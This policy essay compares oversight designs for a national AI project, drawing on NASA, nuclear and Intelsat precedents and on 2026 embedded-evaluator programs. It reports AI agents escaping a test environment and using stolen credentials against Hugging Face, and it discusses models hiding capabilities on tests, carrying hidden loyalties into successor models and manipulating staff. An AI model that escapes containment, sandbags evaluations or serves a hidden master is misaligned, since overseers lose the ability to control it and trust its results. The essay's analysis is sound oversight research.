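The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing shortly after launch. During the 16-day flight, engineers asked for military images of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without destroying one, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The accident investigation board found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when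 managers should have had to prove it was safe.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report called for an independent technical authority with sole power to set technical requirements and grant exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The board had studied the Navy's reactor program and admired that operational managers there couldn't trade away technical requirements.

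NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer, then reorganized it within about a year so that much of the power ran through the directors of its research and flight centers. In 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching *Discovery* because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, reasoning that a crew with a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station. The two officials recorded their objections but didn't appeal, and *Discovery* flew safely on 4 July.

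Griffin may have been right, but the authority could only inform the decision, not make it. This was still a large improvement on 2003, because Griffin knew who disagreed and why, and had to take personal responsibility for the choice. In 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule home without its two astronauts, although Boeing was confident it could carry them safely. NASA's managers agreed with their engineers by the time of that decision, so it doesn't show what would have happened if they had disagreed.

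### A design for a centralized AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 design for a government-run project draws on several of these precedents and is based partly on interviews with AI safety specialists. One part of the design is a board of experts that would approve or reject training runs.

**Reporting triggers.** Technical teams would report to project leaders on a regular schedule, perhaps quarterly. They would also report whenever a model showed an ability from a list agreed in advance, or whenever "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computation. In 2025, OpenAI used a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. If a project increased effective compute a hundredfold, a factor of two would trigger six reports, a factor of four would trigger three, and a factor of six would trigger two.

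For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to get urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. But faster reporting may not be enough. At NASA, news about the foam traveled quickly enough, but managers had already decided that foam was normal. An AI project could come to see a worrying ability the same way if it appeared in three models in a row without causing harm. Reports would be harder to explain away if the project needed an outsider's agreement to raise the threshold.

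Anyone, even a junior researcher, could halt a training run by telling a senior colleague on rotating duty, whose job is to carry out the instruction. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher might then have an hour to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams, and a credible threat would be reported to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Only the board could make the final decision to extend or end the pause. The president could also order an immediate halt, but the order would go through the person on duty because the data center would have no outside connection.

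Letting any staff member halt work could lead to false alarms. If each of a project's 1,000 staff called one groundless halt every ten years, there would be 100 a year. At an hour each, they would take up about 1% of the project's running time, which it could easily tolerate. Sabotage is a more serious concern. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a weaker version of this authority, in which staff request a pause and another team quickly decides whether to grant it.

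Workers at Energy Department sites can already stop a job they think is dangerous, but at Los Alamos that authority didn't fix a shortage of specialists in a plutonium building. Someone senior had to accept a delay of years. This suggests that the main difficulty is sustaining a long pause rather than stopping work initially. The design handles this better than most because a long pause doesn't depend on the project's own managers.

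**A board with binding powers.** The board's members would be civilians, appointed through a process modeled on those of the two nuclear bodies. The board would decide whether to allow training at a new scale and whether staff may use a finished model for particular kinds of research. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is acceptably safe. Proceeding would require a supermajority vote. The burden of proof would therefore fall on those who want to proceed, as the *Columbia* investigators wanted. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced models yet, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

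The 1988 nuclear safety board shows the risk of empty seats, which leave it unable to act. Empty seats on an AI board would halt the project itself, because work would need the board's approval. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, approval would take four votes, so a board with only two members could approve nothing. Halting work is the safer default, but it would put heavy pressure on a president to fill the seats with people who vote yes, or on Congress to change the rule. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has also been narrowing Congress's power to protect members like these from dismissal.

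The design limits the board to technical safety and leaves strategy to others. This separation would be hard to maintain, as Hastings-Woodhouse admits, because a member who believes China is three months behind may accept a risk they would otherwise refuse.

An internal audit team would check whether the project follows its safety rules and whether those rules work. A special inspector general could lead it, because ordinary government auditors know little about AI. A separate team's only job would be to estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk aren't also measuring it.

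NASA's experience supports separating the risk team from the project's managers. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The risk team would also need its own budget, unlike NASA's safety staff in 2003, who relied on the shuttle program for much of their money. Making the auditor an inspector general wouldn't be enough to protect them, since Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general on one night in January 2025.

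A researcher who disagreed with a safety decision could have a formal channel for dissent, with the right to take the disagreement to a panel, stay anonymous by using a representative, and appeal the outcome. The model is a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, must review and resolve a technical disagreement. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, and that retaliation sometimes happens even where agencies forbid it. The channel would have suited the *Columbia* engineers only if the panel could have met within days.

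The precedents cast doubt on Hastings-Woodhouse's view that a single government project would find it easier than competing companies to keep to its pause thresholds. NASA had no rival in flying shuttles, but before the *Columbia* accident its managers were working toward a fixed deadline in February 2004 for a stage of the space station, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it.

### What companies allowed in 2026

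In the autumn of 2026, companies tried out a more limited check, in which outsiders work inside the company and publish what they find. The pressure came largely from an incident at OpenAI that July, when a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR staff got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but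 it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low. But they also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, publicly disagreeing with Anthropic on a question it would normally decide alone.

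But readers couldn't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. For that assessment, the company could remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and a government project would have even stronger reasons to redact.

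OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access on 12 September. Ten days later the company published principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The program it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November brought in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are tighter than Anthropic's:

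| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Works within the selected run and agreed access |
| Apollo Research | Six people study for four months whether models covertly work against their developers | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
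| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on extra access; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The details of METR's and Goodfire's work come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the program fell well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied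 that the industry has no standards for this yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Some of the terms protect the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the deal. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Transluce isn't taking payment, and its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

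Unlike these outsiders, OpenAI's board committee has some power to stop work. OpenAI (2025) described an internal advisory group, which makes recommendations to management, and a board committee, which can delay a major release. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, found this encouraging but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted. It also doubts that the nonprofit is as independent as the company's restructuring required. A committee known to have asked for two delays is better than a safety board with no power to order one. But its authority covers releases, whereas the Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test.

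### The OpenAI firings

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the specific violations or connect them to METR.

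The former employees give a different account. Korbak said he was told, only verbally, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Wang was told that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about how well the company could monitor its newest model and warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

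Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing more private information, and people who work on safety can break rules like anyone else. One fear expressed in the letter, that the firings might end METR's work at OpenAI, didn't come true, because METR was among the assessors the company announced in November. The other fear, that auditors would get much narrower access, looks better founded.

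The dismissal has the same effect on everyone else whoever is right. A researcher deciding whether to tell an outside evaluator about a problem now knows that the evaluator's main contact lost his job and that the company hasn't explained exactly why. This problem would be worse in a state project, where managers could revoke a security clearance and give even less explanation. The simplest protection would be to have someone outside the project review any dismissal of staff who deal with auditors before it takes effect.

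### Two weeks before a deadline

Suppose a project has promised the president a new model in 14 days. An internal evaluator finds that the model does badly on a test of breaking into power-grid software, but succeeds after a little extra training. The extra training may have taught the model the skill, or the model may have had the skill all along and hidden it, which would mean its other test results are unreliable too. Finding out which will take 10 days.

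Under today's rules, without a new law or a special contract, the three structures would handle the finding roughly like this:

| | GOCO | GOGO | Private company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told | The operator's managers, then the department's site office | The laboratory's managers, then the department | The company's safety group and chief executive, and perhaps a board committee |
| Who can halt | The operator's director or the department | The laboratory director, the department head or the president | The chief executive; at OpenAI a board committee can delay the release |
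| Who can overrule a halt | The department, but it needs the operator's staff to restart | The department head or the president | The chief executive, except where a board committee blocks release |
| Who learns of it outside | An inspector general or Congress, if someone tells them | The same, if someone tells them | Embedded evaluators, if it falls within their scope |

In all three, the evaluator first has to persuade a manager who wants to meet the deadline. If that takes five days, the ten days of testing will end on day 15, one day too late, so the model could go out untested even if nobody suppresses the finding.

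GOCO has a modest advantage when the operator is the one who halts work. If the director stops work, as McMillan did, the department can order a restart but can't run the training software itself. It would have to threaten the operator's fee or contract, which takes time and leaves a record. In a government-run laboratory, the department head can replace the director the same day. The advantage disappears if the operator wants to finish and the department doesn't know enough to object.

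A private company could be the most open or the most closed of the three. METR's staff at Anthropic might hear about the problem directly, because the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on the approved list could contact Apollo, but Apollo would have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Transluce could take the matter to the board committee but couldn't publish it while the model remained internal. If officials found out in time, they might also step in, as they did with Fable 5.

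Hastings-Woodhouse's design would change the case most under direct government operation. The evaluator could halt work on the model that morning, the board would hear within hours, and the project would need a supermajority to continue. The five days of persuasion would no longer matter, since the model would stay where it was until the tests were finished. The halt would need to cover use inside the project as well as training and release, because the model already exists by this point and researchers may be running thousands of copies to write code.

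The president could still tell the board that a rival was about to overtake the United States. A board member would then have to weigh a technical warning against a mission, roughly as Griffin did in 2006, but without being responsible for the mission, as Griffin was.

### What would settle the point

A project could measure whether its safety authority weakens as deadlines approach. It would log every serious concern, who raised it, whether anyone halted work, for how long, and who ended the halt. Suppose evaluators raise ten concerns in an ordinary month and managers stop work for three of them. If evaluators still raise ten in the month before a deadline and managers stop work for none, managers are probably deciding based on the deadline. If evaluators raise only two, staff may have given up raising concerns, and an unannounced drill that month would help the project find out whether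 they have.

OpenAI could help now by publishing the dates and reasons for its committee's two delays, and especially whether management already wanted to wait. The delays show that the committee has real authority only if management objected, since it wouldn't have needed that authority to confirm a delay everybody wanted.

The nuclear industry may offer the best comparison. Some companies building test reactors under the Energy Department's authority will later need licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to sell similar designs. Both agencies will then have reviewed much the same reactors, but the department also promotes the technology. If the commission finds serious faults that the department let through, an AI project should keep its safety decisions out of the department that wants the model. If it finds very little, the case for a separate board will depend more on the shuttle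 and Los Alamos, where the people in charge were warned but were slow to act.

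## How a secret project can be held to account

A safety board can stop a model that behaves dangerously, but it offers much less protection if the project's leaders use an obedient model to take or keep power. A single national project would put the country's most capable AI under the control of a few people, and secrecy would hide their decisions from journalists, the courts and most of Congress. Some secrecy would be justified to protect the weights from theft, but the outsiders who are supposed to correct the project's leaders need to know what they are doing.

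### How a few people could use AI to take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed help from many others. A president who ignores an election result needs soldiers to guard buildings and officials to run ministries, and any of them can refuse. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

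One danger is that a leader could openly have loyalty built into AI systems. Suppose the project trains a model to run drones and military logistics and instructs it to obey the president. This may look legitimate because soldiers obey the president too, but soldiers are supposed to refuse unlawful orders, and a model will do so only if someone trains it to. As the model replaces people in the armed forces, fewer are left who could refuse. Loyalty is easiest to build in when the government runs the project directly, because the people who write the model's instructions work for the leader who would benefit. A contractor could object, but officials would set the policy and own the weights. A private company could refuse outright, at least until the government got a copy of the weights and retrained the model.

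An executive or engineer could also give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally in tests but to serve one person when the chance comes. If that model then helped to build its successor, it could pass the loyalty on, and the army might eventually deploy a descendant without knowing whom it served. Insiders told Harris and Harris that AI was already writing up to half of their laboratory's code in February 2025. A hidden loyalty is easiest to create where a small team controls training and nobody outside can check its work. Those conditions could exist in a private company, in a contractor whose government overseers know much less than it does, or in a secret government laboratory that keeps auditors out.

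The third route is exclusive access. The project's leaders might have a far better model than anyone else for months before outsiders knew it existed. They could use it to plan political strategy, break into computer networks or design weapons. If they could run 100,000 copies around the clock, they would have the working hours of about 420,000 full-time employees (168 hours a week against 40), and the copies, unlike employees, could not resign. This is easier with a single project, whoever owns it, than with competing companies, because a rival with a similar model can spot what the leading company is doing and help others to resist.

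Private control concentrates power too. Harris and Harris expect the problem to be just as serious at a company that builds superintelligence, because a few people, or even one, could end up controlling its most advanced work. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed. Citizens can vote out a president and Congress can cut a public project's budget, but neither has comparable power over a company's chief executive, particularly one whose shares carry most of the votes.

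A company, however, doesn't have an army, and the government can arrest executives who break the law. If a president controlled both the army and the best model, it's much less clear who could stop them. Private control therefore seems less dangerous as long as the state remains stronger than the company. That could change if the company's model became good enough to defeat the state's defenses, or if the state came to depend on it.

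### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats the Manhattan Project as the extreme case of a closed national program and writes that officials hid its funding from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress. A few members of Congress did know, however. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators that June. These seven, out of 531 members, helped get the money approved without telling the others what it was for.

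As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated wasteful war spending. In 1943 it began asking about a large plant in Washington State that was part of the atomic bomb project. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to stop, and he agreed. Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president and less than four months before the United States used it.

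The seven congressional leaders who were told about the Manhattan Project could in theory have blocked its funding, but they had no scientists of their own and couldn't check what Secretary of War Henry Stimson told them. An AI project would be harder to hide because of its data centers, but members of Congress could know that a data center exists without knowing whose instructions the model follows.

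### The committee that oversaw the atom

Congress gave itself much stronger oversight powers in 1946, when the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. Bills on civilian or military atomic energy went to this committee alone, as the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* explains, and it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee received secret data that no other committee could see.

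The committee also had people who could understand the data. Before 1946, Congress had relied for information largely on the departments it was supposed to watch. A reorganization that year gave committees professional staff, according to Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004). The committee also gained influence over money. From 1951, three of its members joined the Senate's appropriations committee whenever that committee dealt with atomic matters, according to Power Magazine, although the House's appropriators resisted a similar arrangement.

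Much of the committee's strength came from having no competitor in Congress. Officials who disliked its questions couldn't take their bills to a friendlier committee. Members could serve for as long as they stayed in Congress, so some came to know the program better than the commissioners did. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress hadn't set out to create such a powerful body, and that personalities and circumstances made it one.

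Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy who spent their careers on atomic energy tended to want more of it. One observer credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with nearly all of the country's progress in civilian atomic power. This record suggests that the committee promoted the work it was supposed to oversee. In 1949, when most of the atomic energy commissioners opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build it. Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, who sponsored the Price-Anderson Act limiting the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, were both members.

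The committee's monopoly on information made this bias harder to correct, because other members of Congress didn't know enough to challenge it. According to a 1974 memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, many of them felt poorly informed about atomic matters, even though the committee published numerous unclassified reports. Keeping secrets within one committee also didn't guarantee their safety. On an overnight train to Washington in January 1953, the physicist John Wheeler lost part of the committee staff's secret history of the hydrogen bomb.

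By the 1970s many voters and members of Congress had become worried about reactor safety. The House took away the committee's power over legislation in January 1977, and a law approved that September abolished it and reassigned its work (U.S. Congress (1977)). But the duty to inform Congress survived. Under the provisions reproduced in OpenJurist's *TITLE 42*, the energy secretary must keep the relevant committees "fully and currently informed" of the department's activities. An AI project in the Energy Department would apparently start with that obligation, which private companies don't have.

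In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested the old committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. A senior Republican aide in the Senate told Roll Call that a joint committee would weaken oversight because nobody wants to serve on one. The surviving joint committees have very little influence over legislation, but they also lack the powers that made the old committee attractive.

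For AI, it would make sense to copy the committee's staff, access and influence over money, but not its monopoly on oversight. A second committee responsible for civil liberties could receive the same information and question the same officials. Members could also serve limited terms, although they would then have less time to learn the subject. More people would know the project's secrets, but most would only need to know what the model could do and whose instructions it followed, which is much less useful to a thief than the weights.

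### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Congressional committees often depend on insiders to tell them where to look. Each large department has an inspector general, who can audit its programs, demand documents and report to both the department's head and Congress. The defense secretary can block some inquiries on national security grounds but has to tell Congress. A president who wants to remove an inspector general must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. Trump did neither before the mass dismissals of January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

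Employees who know classified information can't safely take it to a newspaper, because disclosing it may be a crime. Under a 1998 law, intelligence agency employees and contractors can instead take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The whole process can take three weeks even if everyone follows the rules, which would be too slow for a project about to hand over a new model in two weeks.

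Officials don't always follow the rules as Congress understands them. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found it credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". Congress received the complaint about six weeks after it was filed, and only because the inspector general had told the intelligence committees it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

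Contractor staff have more trouble finding the right law, which is a serious problem for a government-owned, contractor-operated project, where they would do nearly all of the research. Several rules could apply:

| Whose work | What the law offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Most federal contractors | Protection for reporting serious wrongdoing to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and eventually a right to sue | No new right to disclose classified information, and intelligence work is excluded |
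| Intelligence contractors | A ban on retaliation, which Congress extended to them in 2018 | The president is responsible for enforcing it |
| Energy Department contractors on defense work | A 1999 program that lets them take classified evidence to certain members and cleared staff of Congress | A civilian AI project might not count as defense work |

Under the general contractor law, an employee who suffers retaliation may have to wait 180 days for the inspector general to investigate before suing. Managers can also retaliate by revoking a researcher's security clearance, which prevents the researcher from doing classified work. Federal rules forbid revoking a clearance as punishment for whistleblowing, but appeals stay mostly within the executive branch. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review the reasons for denying a clearance.

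Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a specific danger to the public, but an AI researcher who suspects that a model has a hidden loyalty may have only a few strange test results. Most of these laws do not cover employees of a private company with no federal contract. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report security flaws or serious dangers.

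Harris and Harris want whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems. They also propose that overseers talk directly and constantly with the project's researchers, which may work better. Researchers would not have to file a complaint to be heard, and officials would bypass the company policy teams that filter what they learn. If a few cleared congressional staff visited the project every week, managers would also find it harder to work out who had told the staff what.

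### Borrowing from nuclear launch control

Better information wouldn't help much if one person could still order the model to do anything. Harris and Harris propose a nuclear-style chain of command in which operators could make only a few narrow decisions alone, and major decisions would require several independent approvals. The project would test the people in the chain for signs of coercion or foreign influence, and would also test the channels they use. If tests showed that a model was very good at persuading people, nobody could question it alone.

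They want all of this in place before the project needs it, because the people in charge of a superintelligent model could prevent anyone from adding checks later. They would also let the project halt development if its oversight seemed likely to fail. They don't specify what would count as a major decision or how many people should approve one.

American nuclear launch procedures are good at stopping a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's approval. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, later said he had told commanders to check any unusual order with him, though he had no clear legal power to stop one. An AI chain of command that gave the president the same sole authority would provide little protection against a president who wanted to use the model to stay in office.

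The number of instructions is also a problem. If 1,000 employees each gave the model 100 instructions a day, the project would need more than 200 reviewers, each reading one a minute for eight hours, to read every instruction once. In practice it would use another model to check them, and that model could have the same hidden loyalty.

A more realistic rule would require several people to approve any of a short list of actions: changing whom the model obeys, removing its restrictions, giving it to the police or armed forces, and letting a small group use a version that nobody else can. At least one approver should be someone the president can't dismiss. That person probably couldn't be a member of Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't veto executive decisions except by passing a law.

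### Letting a company and its government block each other

Keeping the AI in private hands is another way to make the president need someone else's agreement. Under Bostrom's open global investment model, a dangerous plan would need support from both the company and its host government, while in a government project it would need only the government's support. Bostrom also doubts that a nationalized project would necessarily stay under democratic control.

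The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a company can use such a veto, but that it may achieve little. Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon moved to other suppliers. Bostrom recognizes that when several companies compete, one may build what another refuses to. A company's veto is therefore strongest when the company has no close rival, which is also when its leaders have the most power.

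The veto fails if the two sides want the same thing. A president could offer a chief executive protection from regulators in exchange for a model that helps to win elections or track opponents. Neither would have a reason to block the other. This is probably the best argument for involving parties that would lose from such a deal, including other countries.

### Sharing ownership among countries

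The United States has shared an important technology before while keeping most of the control. Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 with the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members supplied capital and paid to use the satellites. In return, they got a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

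Votes in Intelsat depended on expected use, measured mainly by international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5% (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If members couldn't agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

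The Americans got a fast start in exchange for promising to renegotiate. New terms that took effect in 1973 capped their share at 40%, and COMSAT lost management of the system by the end of the decade.

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this structure in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He suggests nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build the AI. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, half split equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies wouldn't get votes.

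The American government could make most decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The founders' condition matters because the voting threshold could be very weak. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were excluded from the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and would have a two-thirds majority by itself. MacAskill's draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, so anyone who took up the plan would need to add the founders' condition.

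The plan includes several safeguards against AI-enabled coups. Limits on the model's instructions count as a major decision, and the draft suggests they should stop the model from being loyal to any single country or person. The project would split the encrypted weights among the founders, if that is technically possible, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. But splitting the weights wouldn't protect a model in use, because the computers running it need the unlocked weights. A government that seized a working data center might be able to copy them.

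Belfield proposes a looser partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. The American government would make the decisions, and the others would have a right to be informed and consulted but no vote. Belfield expects them to have influence anyway because they could withdraw their money, chips or researchers. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter program, in which each partner's level of access depends partly on what it contributes.

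| Arrangement | American votes | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 to 1973 | 60.1% at first, at least 50.5% | United States alone | United States plus 12.5%, or 8.5% on some matters after 60 days |
| MacAskill's proposal | 52% | United States alone | Two-thirds of the votes and six of nine founders |
| Belfield's partnership | No formal vote | United States, after consulting others | The same, but partners can leave |

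Belfield ranks the partnership above both a private and a national project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and avoiding misuse. It ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgments, and the ranking on misuse seems too generous. The data centers would be in the United States under American guards, so an ally that left after training would lose its investment while the Americans kept the model. An ally's threat to leave would be most effective before the model exists, but the ally would also have less to object to then. The split weights and kill switches MacAskill describes would give allies some power after training.

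Critics worry that sharing would slow the project. Intelsat's first agreement took two years, even though the Americans negotiated with only a few allies and left the hardest questions for later. Forethought recommends the same tactics for AI. Once the agreement is signed, voting needn't cause much delay, because the United States could settle ordinary matters alone. The delay before the project starts is more serious, since companies would keep training models while diplomats negotiated. Belfield accepts that building such institutions could take years or decades.

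Leaks through allies are also a fair concern. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, was a British citizen who came to Los Alamos with the British team. In 2016 hackers stole data on the F-35 from a small Australian contractor. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and would run the project's security itself. Allies also don't need a complete copy of the weights to prevent a coup, only access to the model's instructions and test results and a say before anyone changes whom it obeys.

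The most difficult objection is that the United States may not want partners. It stopped sharing atomic secrets with Britain after the war, and its restriction on Fable 5 made no exception for citizens of close allies. Intelsat is only weak evidence that it would accept partners, because satellites were useless without ground stations abroad and the armed forces kept separate systems.

MacAskill replies that allies have more leverage over AI than they had over satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that nobody can yet replace in the production of advanced chips, and the Dutch government could threaten to withhold them. He admits that such threats look unlikely today and would become plausible only if governments thought they were about to lose control of their future. Belfield adds that allies could share the cost, and thought in 2024 that building a cluster worth hundreds of billions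 of dollars would mean "betting the company". That argument is weaker now that the largest companies spend on that scale without help. Chips and researchers now give the United States better reasons than money to want partners.

### Tests to run before a project exists

Much of this disagreement is about whether outsiders could detect and stop an abuse of power. Governments could start testing this now, beginning with whether auditors can find hidden loyalties in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. The goal was to please a flawed grading system, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether auditors could find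 a loyalty that a skilled insider had tried hard to hide.

A government could repeat the exercise with models that secretly favor a particular person. It would give one team everything the developers have, another the access that METR's staff have at Anthropic, and a third only the written reports that Congress would normally receive. If only the first team found the hidden loyalty, a committee that relied on reports couldn't honestly tell the public that the project was under control, so it would need its own auditors inside the project.

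The whistleblower rules are even easier to test. A contractor employee at an Energy Department laboratory could file a realistic but invented complaint about a classified AI system, with only the inspector general and a few members of Congress knowing it was a test. They would record how many days the complaint took to reach cleared congressional staff, whether managers learned the employee's name, and whether the staff understood the problem it described. Officials could also rehearse an unlawful order, such as an instruction to make the model obey one politician, and count how many people passed it on, and they should give the model the same order.

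Allies could test shared control on an ordinary open model, whose theft would do no harm. Nine governments would each hold part of the key, vote on changes to the model's instructions and practice shutting it down. Each would also receive slightly different decoy documents, so that a leaked copy would show where it came from. If six governments could approve a change within a day and the decoys stayed secret, the objections about speed and leaks would look much weaker, and Belfield's larger pilot project would be worth trying. If the votes took weeks or the decoys leaked, a country worried about coups would do better to keep several competing developers than to put its best model in one place and hope its partners could guard it.
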